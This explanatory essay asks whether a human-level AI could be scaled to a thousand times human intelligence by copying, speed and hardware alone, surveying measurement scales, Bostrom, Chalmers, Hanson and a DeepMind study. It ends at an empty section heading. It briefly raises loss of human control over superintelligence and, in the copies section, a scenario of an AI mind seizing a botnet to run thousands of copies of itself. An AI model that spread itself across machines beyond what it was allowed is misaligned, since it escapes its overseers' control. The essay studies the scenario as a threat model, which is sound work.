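# Could human-level AI be scaled to a thousand times human intelligence without self-improvement?

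## The question and the terms it uses

Superintelligence usually means a machine far more capable than people across nearly every field of thought. Many accounts of how one might arise involve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the next round of research. Another argument is that self-improvement isn't necessary, because once a machine thinks about as well as a person, its owners could achieve vast capability just by copying it, running it faster and giving it more hardware.

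Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, used the figure of a thousand in a long post on 22 November 2026, which warned that superintelligence "is arriving". He found it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement" and, according to TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*, "equally hard" to imagine them keeping control of a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field". He named both dangers without writing that one must produce the other. The rest of his post, however, does rely on self-improvement. Business Today reported his argument that models could automate AI research and improve themselves because this research demands less intellect than the Riemann Hypothesis. A mathematician working with an AI model had just released a proof of that hypothesis,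 a famous problem about prime numbers.

A day later, Wang added that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had called on all laboratories to put the vast majority of their computing power into serving people and customers rather than into recursive self-improvement, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). Suppose the laboratories went further and put no computing power into self-improvement. Their chips would run ever more copies of human-level systems, and none of those copies would work on AI. If this could still produce something a thousand times as capable as a person, a rule against self-improvement would not remove the other danger Wang raised.

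### Human level, and what lies above it

"Human-level" here means the level of an ordinary person. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of what might follow human-level AI, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system with at least median human performance on most cognitive tasks. The choice of level matters once the system is copied, because a million average generalists are a different workforce from a million research physicists. An argument that starts with the physicists has already assumed much of its conclusion.

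Their bar for superintelligence is much higher than "smarter than any one person". They require a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and that finishes perhaps ten times sooner. The experts can use only the technology of 2010. Without a limit like this, they could match any superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer. A machine at expert level in every field, but no higher, would be smarter than any one person but would not meet their bar.

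Under this definition, a single superintelligence may consist of millions of instances working in parallel. A large enough organisation of human-level machines could then qualify even if no member were smarter than a person. Someone who thinks "a thousand times smarter" must describe one mind will not accept that, but the disagreement is partly about what the phrase means.

Real AI systems reach and pass the human level at different times in different abilities. Ethan Mollick, an academic who writes about AI, calls this profile "jagged AGI", according to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a set of small, unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, a software frame in which the model carries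 forward only the notes it chooses to keep, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It scored 99.9% on another harness that also preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, which suggests that much of the gap was due to memory. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, yet its scores on these games were so low that they puzzled OpenAI, as the company recounted in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, unproved since 1859, that he had developed with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and within a day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified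 it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge directed the project toward a promising approach, and Claude then made advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He said that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

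An AI at human level on every task, as in the question, is therefore an idealisation. Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks by the time it reaches the human median on the rest. Copying such a system would multiply its strengths but leave the same gaps in every copy.

### Copies and computation

A trained AI model is stored as a large file of numbers called weights. To use it, engineers load the weights onto chips and start a process that takes in text or images and produces output. Each running process is a copy, or instance, of the model, and one file can supply as many instances as the chips have room for.

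An AI can be copied exactly, and the copy can include what an instance has experienced as well as its program. An owner could let one instance gain experience in a speciality, save its state, start ten thousand more from that state, and halt them when demand falls. By contrast, a hospital that wants a second human surgeon has to find one or wait years for one to be trained.

Training compute is the computation used to make a model, and inference compute is the computation used to run it. A developer uses training compute once per model and inference compute whenever a copy does any work. Inference compute can be used to run more copies, run them faster, or let them think longer about a single problem, which is called test-time scaling. These uses share the same chips, so computation used to run more copies is not available to make them faster.

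Effective compute is the amount of computation adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the computation, the effective compute of a fixed stock of chips triples. Genewein and colleagues estimate yearly gains of roughly 1.5 times in hardware per dollar, 2.5 times in spending on hardware and 3 times in algorithmic efficiency. These multiply to 11.25, which they round down to ten, and they warn that every factor is uncertain. At ten times a year, effective compute grows a thousandfold in three years. Without the algorithmic gains, growth is 3.75 times a year, and a thousandfold increase takes a little over five years if spending keeps rising at that pace. A thousandfold increase in input is thus a fairly ordinary extrapolation, but how much it would increase intelligence is a separate question.

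Scaling, in the strict sense, means adding resources such as chips, running time, data or copies to a design that stays the same. Genewein and colleagues concede that running more copies of a system, the simplest form of scaling, does not make the individual model more intelligent. They add that more copies could still be enough to run large organisations of digital workers that are collectively much more capable.

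### What "without self-improvement" allows

Whether an advance counts as self-improvement depends on who does the research. The question allows people to copy the system, run the copies for longer, and build more and better chips. It also allows them to find ways to run the same model with less computation, so that the same hardware can run more copies.

They may also train a larger model of the same design on more data. This counts as scaling because the field has mostly used the word that way, and because people can do it without any AI contributing to the research. It is the most generous item on the list, since the larger model has new weights and may well be a smarter system. A reader who takes "scaled" to mean "copied and sped up" could object to including it.

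AI research done by AI counts as self-improvement, so the question excludes it. This includes a copy of the AI devising a better training algorithm, laying out a chip or choosing its successor's architecture, even if a person approves the result. The question also excludes wholly new designs from human researchers, because the design must stay the same. Genewein and colleagues describe four pathways beyond human level: scaling, new paradigms, collectives of agents and recursive improvement. Only scaling and collectives are considered here.

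Excluding self-improvement is an artificial assumption. AI tools already speed up some of the coding in AI research, and a company with a million human-level AI workers would have strong reason to assign some of them to building the next model. The assumption is useful because it isolates what the other workers could achieve.

Whether AI copies that learn on the job and share what they learn count as self-improving depends on how broadly the term is defined. Genewein and colleagues write that recursive self-improvement, in its narrowest sense, means AI systems producing better code and designs for the next AI systems. They then widen the term by analogy with human history. People have grown more capable through culture, by leaving behind tools, proofs and textbooks that save others effort, and through the division of labour, which frees resources for further specialisation. AI systems could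 do both without changes to their code. A thousand copies with a common notebook would therefore be improving themselves in the wide sense as soon as the notebook held a useful entry, though in the narrow sense they would only be a scaled system.

Both readings of "without self-improvement" have problems. If the condition forbids all learning on the job, the machine is hardly human-level, since an ordinary person gets better at a new job within weeks. If it allows all such learning, the machine can still improve itself. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program for chess, shogi and Go, reached superhuman play by training on its own games while its basic design stayed fixed. Developers of language models now rely heavily on synthetic training tasks, and some of the data comes from other models, so even having people train a larger model can involve a self-improvement loop.

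It is reasonable to say that self-improvement begins when copies of a model change the weights of the next one. Under this rule, copies may write things down and read one another's notes, as human colleagues do, but once their experience is trained into the next model's weights, they have helped to build it. The distinction is less clear when an owner duplicates the full working memory of the copy that has learned the most. This requires no new training, yet it transfers more than human colleagues can, because they have to put what they know into words and lose much of it.

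### Where the distinction comes from

The self-improvement argument dates to 1965, when the British statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine would design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. His argument starts with a machine already above the human level, so it doesn't cover a machine that only equals a person, or a great many such machines.

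Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of prediction, began lower. In a 1985 paper on the time scale of artificial intelligence he considered what would happen if society kept buying human-level machines and set them to work beside the human researchers who make computing cheaper. In simplified form, let $x$ be the computing power that a dollar buys, $H$ the number of human researchers and $mx$ the number of machine researchers that a fixed yearly budget pays for. If progress is proportional to the size of the whole research community, then

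$$\frac{dx}{dt} = kx(H + mx).$$

As computing gets cheaper, a fixed budget buys more machines, whose research makes computing cheaper still, and $x$ reaches infinity at a finite date. Genewein and colleagues credit Solomonoff with the first discussion of such hyperbolic growth in connection with AI self-improvement. His machines never need to be smarter than people, because the growth comes from their increasing number. But they take part in the research, so his result relies on the self-improvement that the question excludes. If $m$ is zero, so that only people do research, the equation becomes $dx/dt = kHx$, and growth is exponential. A fixed budget still eventually buys a thousand times as many machines, but human research sets the pace and $x$ stays finite at every date.

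Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, distinguished two kinds of superhuman intelligence that the earlier arguments had treated as one. In his 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he treated a human-equivalent mind running faster as superhuman only in a weak sense. He thought "strong superhumanity" would be something more, though he conceded that it was hard to say what, and he illustrated the difference with a dog's mind running at very high speed.

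The standard version of this distinction comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds that together far outperform any existing group or system across many general fields. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind, and the quality of its thinking is vastly better. Running a human-level AI on faster chips moves toward speed superintelligence, and copying it moves toward collective superintelligence if the copies can work together. The dispute over scaling is largely about whether enough speed and copies can substitute for quality, and whether a larger model of the same design would provide that quality anyway.

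## What "a thousand times human intelligence" could measure

"A thousand times" makes sense only on a ratio scale, such as weight, where zero means none of the quantity and equal steps are equal amounts. A 20-kilogram sack weighs twice as much as a 10-kilogram one. A ranking scale only puts things in order, so finishing first rather than tenth doesn't mean a runner was ten times as fast. Temperature in Celsius has equal steps, but its zero is the freezing point of water, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

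One way to test whether a ratio is meaningful is to change the units and see if it stays the same. A sack that weighs twice as much as another in kilograms also weighs twice as much in pounds. But 20 and 10 degrees Celsius are 68 and 50 degrees Fahrenheit, so the ratio falls from 2 to 1.36. On a ranking scale, any rule that keeps the order is equally valid. Cubing every exam score leaves the ranks unchanged, but a score that was twice another becomes eight times as high.

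### IQ

IQ began as a ratio. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, recount that the psychologist William Stern divided a child's mental age by their real age and multiplied by 100, so a ten-year-old who performed like a normal twelve-year-old had an IQ of 120. By that formula, a ten-year-old with a thousand times the average IQ would have a mental age of 10,000 years. Psychologists have since abandoned mental age, which never suited adults. They now fit test scores to a bell curve with a mean of 100 and, in the United States, usually a standard deviation of 15. An IQ of 130 is two standard deviations above the mean, higher than that of about 98% of people.

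A thousand times the average IQ would be 100,000, which is 6,660 standard deviations above the mean. An IQ of roughly 195, about 6.3 standard deviations above the mean, is enough to rank a person above everyone else alive, so there is nobody to compare higher scores with. An IQ of zero would be a very rare low rank rather than an absence of intelligence. Legg and Hutter looked for an absolute measure because they expected some machines to outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and a scale tied to a comparison group would shift with every advance in technology.

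### The Legg-Hutter score

Their starting point is an informal definition: intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They turn it into a formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, which can be a game, a puzzle or any other task that a computer could simulate. It answers each action with an observation and a reward.
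- $E$ is the set of all such environments in which the total reward can never exceed 1.
- $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes $\mu$ on a chosen reference computer.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's score, the sum of its expected rewards after each has been multiplied by the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$.

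Each extra bit in the program that describes an environment halves that environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about a thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits about a millionth, so simple environments dominate the total.

This score has a real zero, for an agent that never earns any reward. It also has a ceiling. The weights add up to at most 1, a standard property of this way of measuring program length, and no environment pays out more than 1, so no agent can score above 1. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that always picks the action with the greatest expected reward and that no real computer could run. A machine with a thousand times the human score is therefore possible only if

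$$\Upsilon(\text{human}) \le \frac{\Upsilon(\text{AIXI})}{1000}.$$

If people reach even a tenth of the maximum, nothing can be more than ten times as intelligent as a person by this measure. Nobody knows the human score. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in extremely simple environments but are unsure about complex ones, since much of the brain specialises in handling information from the human senses. Because the simplest environments carry most of the weight, a human score below a thousandth of the maximum seems unlikely.

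Even a ratio below the ceiling would be hard to trust. Legg and Hutter admit that changing the reference computer can change agents' relative scores. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their focus on performance in decision making but rejects their use of Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence, to justify favouring simple environments. The measure is also difficult to apply in practice because it is only asymptotically computable, meaning that a calculation can get ever closer to the true score without finishing, as Legg and Veness note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011). Genewein and colleagues take from the measure the idea that intelligence is a continuum with room above the human level, but they don't use the score literally.

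Any measure of average success has a similar ceiling. Suppose a person solves 90% of a set of problems and a machine solves 99.99%. The machine solves 1.11 times as many, but it fails a thousandth as often. Both figures are correct, so someone who wants a large number can compare failure rates. The success rate can rise a thousandfold only on problems that people solve at most once in a thousand attempts.

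### Elo ratings

The Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, measures differences in skill. If player A has rating $R_A$ and player B has rating $R_B$, the share of the points that A can expect from their games is

$$P_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{P_A}{1-P_A} = 10^{(R_A - R_B)/400}.$$

The second expression gives A's odds. Odds of 1,000 to 1 require a gap of $400 \times \log_{10} 1000 = 1{,}200$ points. Predictions depend only on the gap between ratings, so adding 5,000 points to every rating would change none of them. A player rated 2,800 is therefore not twice as good as one rated 1,400.

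Odds do allow ratios, but they can make ordinary human differences look enormous. The best human chess players have ratings a little above 2,800, and many club players are near 1,600. By the formula, the champion is already a thousand times better than the club player. The choice between points and odds also affects what counts as fast progress. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad cites roughly linear gains in chess and Go ratings from exponential growth in computing power as evidence that intelligence grows slowly. But a steady gain in points is exponential growth in odds.

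### METR's time horizon

METR, an independent AI safety research organisation, rates AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Time has a true zero, so this measure allows ratios. A ten-hour task is twice as long as a five-hour one, whether measured in hours or minutes.

The length of a task is the time it takes a human expert. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation hires skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates. The suite has about 230 tasks in about 80 families, by the count of METR (2026) in a study of its own modelling assumptions, and they come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR runs each model six times on each task. It then fits a curve to the results, using the logarithm of the human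 time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The curve can take the form

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $p(t)$ is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time $t$, and $\beta$ sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. At $t = h$ the chance is one half, and $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon. It describes the difficulty of the tasks rather than the time the AI spends on them, which is typically several times less than a person would need.

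In May 2026 METR put the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update METR published on 20 November, adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A thousand times 16 hours is 16,000 hours, or about eight working years.

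The exact values are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026), found that a plausible systematic error in the human times would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is small compared with a factor of a thousand, and interpreting the ratio is a harder problem.

Multiplying task length by ten does not always add the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI models without METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models barely changed between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold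 increases.

A longer horizon can also come from fewer mistakes rather than better ideas. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model has the same small chance of a fatal error in every hour of a task. Its 50% horizon is then inversely proportional to its error rate, so cutting the rate to a thousandth would make the horizon a thousand times longer. The model would be far more reliable and useful, but it might not have any new insights.

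The figure also depends on the tasks and the conditions. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* uses a different set of tasks and puts the horizon of OpenAI's Astra at probably 15 to 40 minutes when it has to answer without writing out its reasoning. Ramez Naam, a critic of AI forecasts, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizon greatly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives his argument some support. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46% of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The models and the method of measurement were different, but the task length at which the agents succeeded about half the time was a few hours rather than 16. Models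 also lag where success depends on judgment. Newsroom America reported that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

Finally, humans have no time horizon to multiply by a thousand. The horizon is measured in human time, and a person with enough time can in principle finish any task that METR has timed people completing. A problem that no person has solved has no measured length. The time horizon can therefore compare machines with each other, but it can't measure how far a machine exceeds the best people can do.

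### Work and speed

A simpler measure is the number of person-years of work done per year. Zero means no work, and two means the work of two people. If one copy of a human-level AI does as much in a year as one person, a thousand copies do a thousand person-years, provided there is enough separate work for them. Scaling can reach a thousand most easily on this measure, because it takes only more chips and the power to run them.

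The measure is weak because it counts effort rather than results. In a METR investigation of Anthropic, staff who used the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks were rising only about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. The productivity figure comes from informal polls and interviews and may well be too high. Even so, the amount of work can increase many times over while progress speeds up much less.

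"A thousand times" could also refer to speed, but working a thousand times as fast is different from doing a thousand times as much work. METR points out that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are not a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them in parallel. A thousand copies of an AI could finish them in an hour. Debugging a complex system is harder to divide, because each repair exposes new faults that only someone who knows what has already failed can understand. If such a job takes one worker a thousand hours, extra copies may help little, but a single copy running a thousand times as fast would finish in an hour.

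### If intelligence is not one quantity

Thorstad notes that several commentators doubt whether general intelligence is a coherent concept. If it isn't, there is no quantity to multiply by a thousand. Present AI systems give the doubt some force, because their performance can vary too much between tasks for an average to describe it well. At OpenAI, agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

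Thorstad accepts the concept for the sake of argument but asks what the large multiples mean. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence grew in proportion to transistor count, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years. He argues that anyone who makes such a claim must say which notion of intelligence would make it true, and why we should expect a machine with that much of it to have extraordinary powers. Both requirements apply to the AI researchers Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel, whom he quotes as setting a minimum target of "2–3 orders of magnitude" above the human level, or a hundred to a thousand times human intelligence.

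The reply to Thorstad's demand for a definition is that the argument needs only outcomes. Thorstad allows that it may be possible to restate the case for explosive growth without the concept of general intelligence, and Legg and Hutter hold that a system's inner workings don't matter if it performs well in a wide range of environments. This reply works as long as the claim is about a particular outcome. But "a thousand times smarter in every field" then becomes a separate claim about each field, and evidence from software engineering doesn't settle the one about medicine.

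Three outcomes could reasonably go by the name of "a thousand times human intelligence":

- **A thousand times the work.** The system does in a year what a thousand people would do.
- **A thousand times the speed.** It finishes a given piece of thinking in a thousandth of the time, so a working year of 2,000 hours takes two hours.
- **Success where every human group would fail.** It solves problems that no group of people could solve, however large the group and however long it worked. This isn't literally a multiple, but it is closest to what most people mean by superintelligence.

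A system could do a thousand times as much work as a human, and think a thousand times as fast, yet still fail at problems that no human group can solve. Thorstad's other demand therefore still applies to anyone who expects scaling to produce superintelligence. They have to explain how more work or faster thinking would solve such problems.

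## The case that copying, speed and hardware are enough

People who expect scaling to be enough start from the fact that a human-level AI would be a computer program, and programs are easy to copy. Their argument has five premises:

1. An owner can copy a human-level AI exactly, including everything it has learned.
2. Once the first one exists, another copy costs only the chips and electricity it runs on.
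3. The AI can run faster than a human brain.
4. There is enough hardware for a great many copies, either when the first one arrives or within a few years.
5. The copies can work together on a single problem.

They conclude that the copies, taken together, would be far more capable than any group of people.

Copying, low running costs and plentiful hardware are enough to give the owner vastly more human-level work, even if every copy thinks at human speed and works alone. The five premises don't establish the stronger conclusion that scaling would produce a mind beyond any person, because none of them implies that a copy becomes smarter. Speed would be enough only if a very fast ordinary thinker counts as a greater mind, and cooperation only if the whole group counts as one mind. Anyone who rejects both ways of counting needs a sixth premise, that extra hardware improves the quality of a single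 system's thinking.

### Copies as workers

Copying is the least controversial premise. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom list fast, exact copying as one of software's most basic features, provided there is hardware to run the copies. A child, by contrast, needs nine months in the womb and then two or three decades before it can do productive work, and raising one in the United States cost an average of $216,000 to $252,000 over 18 years, as Sotala noted in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012). Genewein and colleagues think a laboratory could probably run about twenty times as many artificial researchers within hours by taking chips from other work, or within weeks if it had to install new ones.

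In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson worked out what cheap copying would do to an economy whose workers are uploads, human minds moved into computers by modelling the small units of the brain. He expected uploads to reproduce quickly and wages to fall, while total wealth rose. Sotala explains that employers would copy whichever mind will do a job for the lowest wage until nobody needs more workers of that type. A new copy is profitable as long as it earns more than its hardware costs, so wages would fall until they barely cover the hardware. Each upload would be poor, but as a group they could quickly dominate large parts of the economy.

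None of these workers has to be smarter than the person whose brain the engineers copied, so Hanson's scenario is a case for the weak conclusion. It is a good case because ordinary profit would be enough to create an enormous population without anyone planning it. But profit also limits that population, since there is no commercial reason to make another copy once it would earn less than it costs to run. A thousand times the work requires a thousand times the hardware and enough tasks that are still worth paying for.

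Uploads are only one way to get such workers. Holden Karnofsky, who writes the blog Cold Takes, based much of his picture of digital people on Hanson's later book *Age of Em*. He thinks any technology that could duplicate human minds and give people extreme control over their experiences and environment would have similar consequences. An AI that had never been a person could also fill these jobs if it were able to do the work.

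The number of copies depends heavily on how much computation each one needs. Sotala imagined a mind that took over as many computers as the largest known botnet, a network of machines under a hacker's control. If each computer were a hundred times as powerful as those of 2012 and the mind needed $10^{13}$ operations per second, it could run 12,000 copies of itself. But his survey gives a range of $10^{18}$ to $10^{25}$ operations per second for an upload. Even at the lowest figure, the same network could not run one copy at human speed.

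### Speed

Sotala points out that an organisation can do more things at once by adding members, but it cannot make its members think faster. This is a response to Bach, who argued in 2010 that corporations, governments and universities are themselves intelligent agents, more powerful than any individual. On Bach's view, human-level AI would only give organisations more of the kind of power they already have.

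A mind running just 10% faster than a human would gain more than a month of extra thinking every year. At a hundred times human speed, a team could go through a century of drafts, criticism and corrections in one year, if the work consisted only of thinking. Hiring more people could not achieve this, because each correction has to wait for the draft before it. Speed is therefore the premise that most clearly distinguishes a large population of AI copies from an equally large group of people.

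More chips don't automatically make a mind faster, however. Computers have gained much of their recent power from processors that work side by side, and some steps in a program have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Amdahl's law gives the effect. If a fraction $f$ of a program's work can be divided among $n$ processors, the program runs faster by a factor of

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/n}.$$

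Suppose 95% of an AI's thinking can be divided in this way. A thousand processors would then make it just under 20 times as fast, and adding more could never push it past 20, because the remaining 5% would take as long as before. Sotala notes that extra processors may still be useful, because they can solve a larger problem in the same time. A mind with more of them might follow several lines of thought at once, or take more into account before deciding.

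Speed may not count as intelligence at all. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) treats the two as independent, so a mind that only becomes faster has not become more intelligent. This may seem too strict when there is a deadline. If an epidemic will peak in a month, a group that can do ten years of thinking in that month has an ability that no human group has. Without a deadline, though, a faster mind can solve only what the same mind could solve at normal speed with more time. A person who could not solve a problem in ten thousand years of work could not solve it in ten years at a thousand times the speed either.

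### Hardware that is ready before the software

An older version of the hardware premise does not require any chips to be built after the AI arrives. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, examined an argument that several AI researchers had made from the falling price of computers. These researchers predicted that processing power greater than a human brain's would become cheap within a few decades, and that programmers would then probably need no more than another two decades to write human-level software. They concluded that human-level AI would probably exist before 2060.

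If the software takes longer than that, computers keep improving in the meantime, and by the time programmers find the right program, they have far more hardware than one copy needs. Sotala calls this a hardware overhang. Sandberg's summary of the argument, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), holds that an early singularity would probably be slower and more predictable than a late one. The overhang explains the difference, since an early AI would have to wait for hardware, while a late one could be copied many times immediately.

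If the software were only a few years late, falling prices alone would not produce a very large overhang. If the computing power that a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.5 each year, the estimate Genewein and colleagues use, a fixed budget buys a thousand times as much after about 17 years. A thousandfold overhang would therefore require the software to arrive about 17 years after the hardware for one copy became affordable. Chalmers believed in 2010 that software was the main bottleneck and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, so such a gap seemed possible then.

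A hardware overhang caused by late software seems less likely now, because AI developers use all the hardware they can get to train their models. In 2022 Karnofsky made a version of the argument that doesn't depend on software being late. Training a model takes far more computation than running one copy of it, so whoever trains the first human-level AI can use the same computers to run a very large number of copies. If this is right, the first human-level AI would arrive with enough hardware to run a large workforce of copies.

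The argument is weaker if running a human-level AI takes a lot of computation. A system that has to think for hours about each problem takes up many chips, so the training cluster can run fewer copies. Genewein and colleagues allow that an early human-level AI could be so expensive that its owner can run only 1,000 instances. The argument then depends on how quickly hardware and efficiency improve.

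### Whether hardware can make one mind better

Chalmers considers whether the method that produces a human-level AI could also produce "AI+", a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. He calls a method "extendible" if it can easily be improved to yield more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, since no ordinary improvement to it would reliably produce geniuses.

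Brain emulation has the same problem. If early emulations are poor, engineers could make them more accurate, but even a perfect emulation of an ordinary person would be no more intelligent than that person. Chalmers concludes that brain emulation "will not on its own suffice" for AI+. He thinks emulated brains running on faster hardware or in large clusters might create AI+ sooner than people could, but they would do so by researching intelligence, which is the kind of self-improvement the question excludes. By Chalmers's standards, Hanson's uploads could do unlimited work without producing a mind more intelligent than any person's, unless some of them worked on AI.

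Machine learning looks more promising. Chalmers expects that if it produces a human-level AI, people will soon be able to improve the learning algorithm and extend the learning process. Extending the process can mean training a larger model of the same design on more data, which counts as scaling here. Engineers could then make the system more intelligent than the most intelligent person, without help from AI.

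His reasons for expecting this are general. Better computer products soon replace existing ones, and he finds it implausible that human intelligence is the limit of what anyone can build. These are reasonable grounds for thinking that smarter systems are possible, but they don't show that the method used for the first human-level AI will keep working beyond that level, or how much more computation each improvement would take.

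His argument also doesn't reach superintelligence without self-improvement. Chalmers defines "AI++" as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His step from AI+ to AI++ relies on I. J. Good's reasoning that each machine will design a better one. If AI is barred from doing AI research, his argument supports expecting a machine somewhat smarter than the smartest person, but not one vastly smarter.

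Others have looked to brains for a link between hardware and quality of thought. Sotala cites studies that found that brain size correlates with intelligence within rats, within humans and across species, and suggests that more parallel power could make a mind generally more intelligent. Bostrom makes a similar comparison in a passage from *Superintelligence*, reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. He writes that minor differences in brain volume and wiring between humans and other apes have had enormous consequences for what each has achieved, and he expects the far greater changes possible in machines to matter even more.

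This evidence supports training larger models better than it supports running the same model on more chips. A larger brain learns to use its extra neurons as it develops, much as a larger model learns to use its extra capacity in training. Adding chips to a trained model is more like adding brain tissue to an adult chimpanzee, and nobody has made a chimpanzee more intelligent that way. Human and ape brains also differ in wiring, which would be a difference of design in a computer, so comparing them cannot show the effect of size alone.

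Genewein and colleagues argue, without relying on biology, that more computation should produce more intelligence if search is central to intelligence. Learning can be understood as a search through possible models of the world, and planning as a search through possible futures, so more computation allows more of both. But they add that giving more computation to a brute-force search, which tries every possibility in turn, fails in almost every realistic domain, including chess. The breakthroughs came from methods that narrow the search, such as rules of thumb and learned estimates of which positions are worth examining. If the design stays the same, better methods of this kind have to come from training, and whether training a larger model provides enough of them is an empirical question.

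### What digital minds gain from more computation

Genewein and colleagues give the fullest recent version of the argument. They list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence, all of which grow with more or faster computation. The last column sorts these advantages by the conclusion they support, which the study does not do.

| Advantage | What it allows | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|---|
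| Input and output speed | An AI can take in several books in seconds | More work |
| Internal processing speed | It can think faster, or explore more possibilities at once | More work, and perhaps better thinking |
| Working memory and memorisation | It can hold far more information in mind than a person can | Better thinking |
| Substrate independence | It can move to a faster or more efficient computer, perhaps while running | More work |
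| Lossless replication | Its owner can save, restore and copy it together with its experience | More work |
| High-bandwidth sharing of experience | Copies can replay one another's experience or combine what they learn | Better cooperation |

The clearest way more hardware could produce a better mind is by expanding its working memory. A person studying a large legal code has to keep rereading earlier chapters and may never notice that two distant clauses conflict. A system that could consider the whole code at once might notice the conflict immediately, even if it reasoned about any two clauses no better than a lawyer. Keeping enough facts in mind at once may be enough to solve some problems that seem to require genius.

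A machine's greater bandwidth might also be a disadvantage. Genewein and colleagues report an argument by N. Lawrence that people develop deep models of the world because they can take in and pass on so little information, so they have to compress what they know into abstractions to plan and communicate. A machine with much greater bandwidth might not need such abstractions and so might never learn to form them. Training on human data seems to give AI systems at least some of the abstractions people use, but Genewein and colleagues consider it unclear whether this is enough.

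Sharing experience among copies is hard to reconcile with a ban on self-improvement. Copies could read one another's records without changing the underlying model. But Genewein and colleagues also describe identical instances that average their gradient updates, the small adjustments a model makes to its weights as it learns. Every copy would then learn from what all the others had done. This would give the copies a great advantage over human colleagues, but they would also be training their own successor.

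### Passing the test as a group

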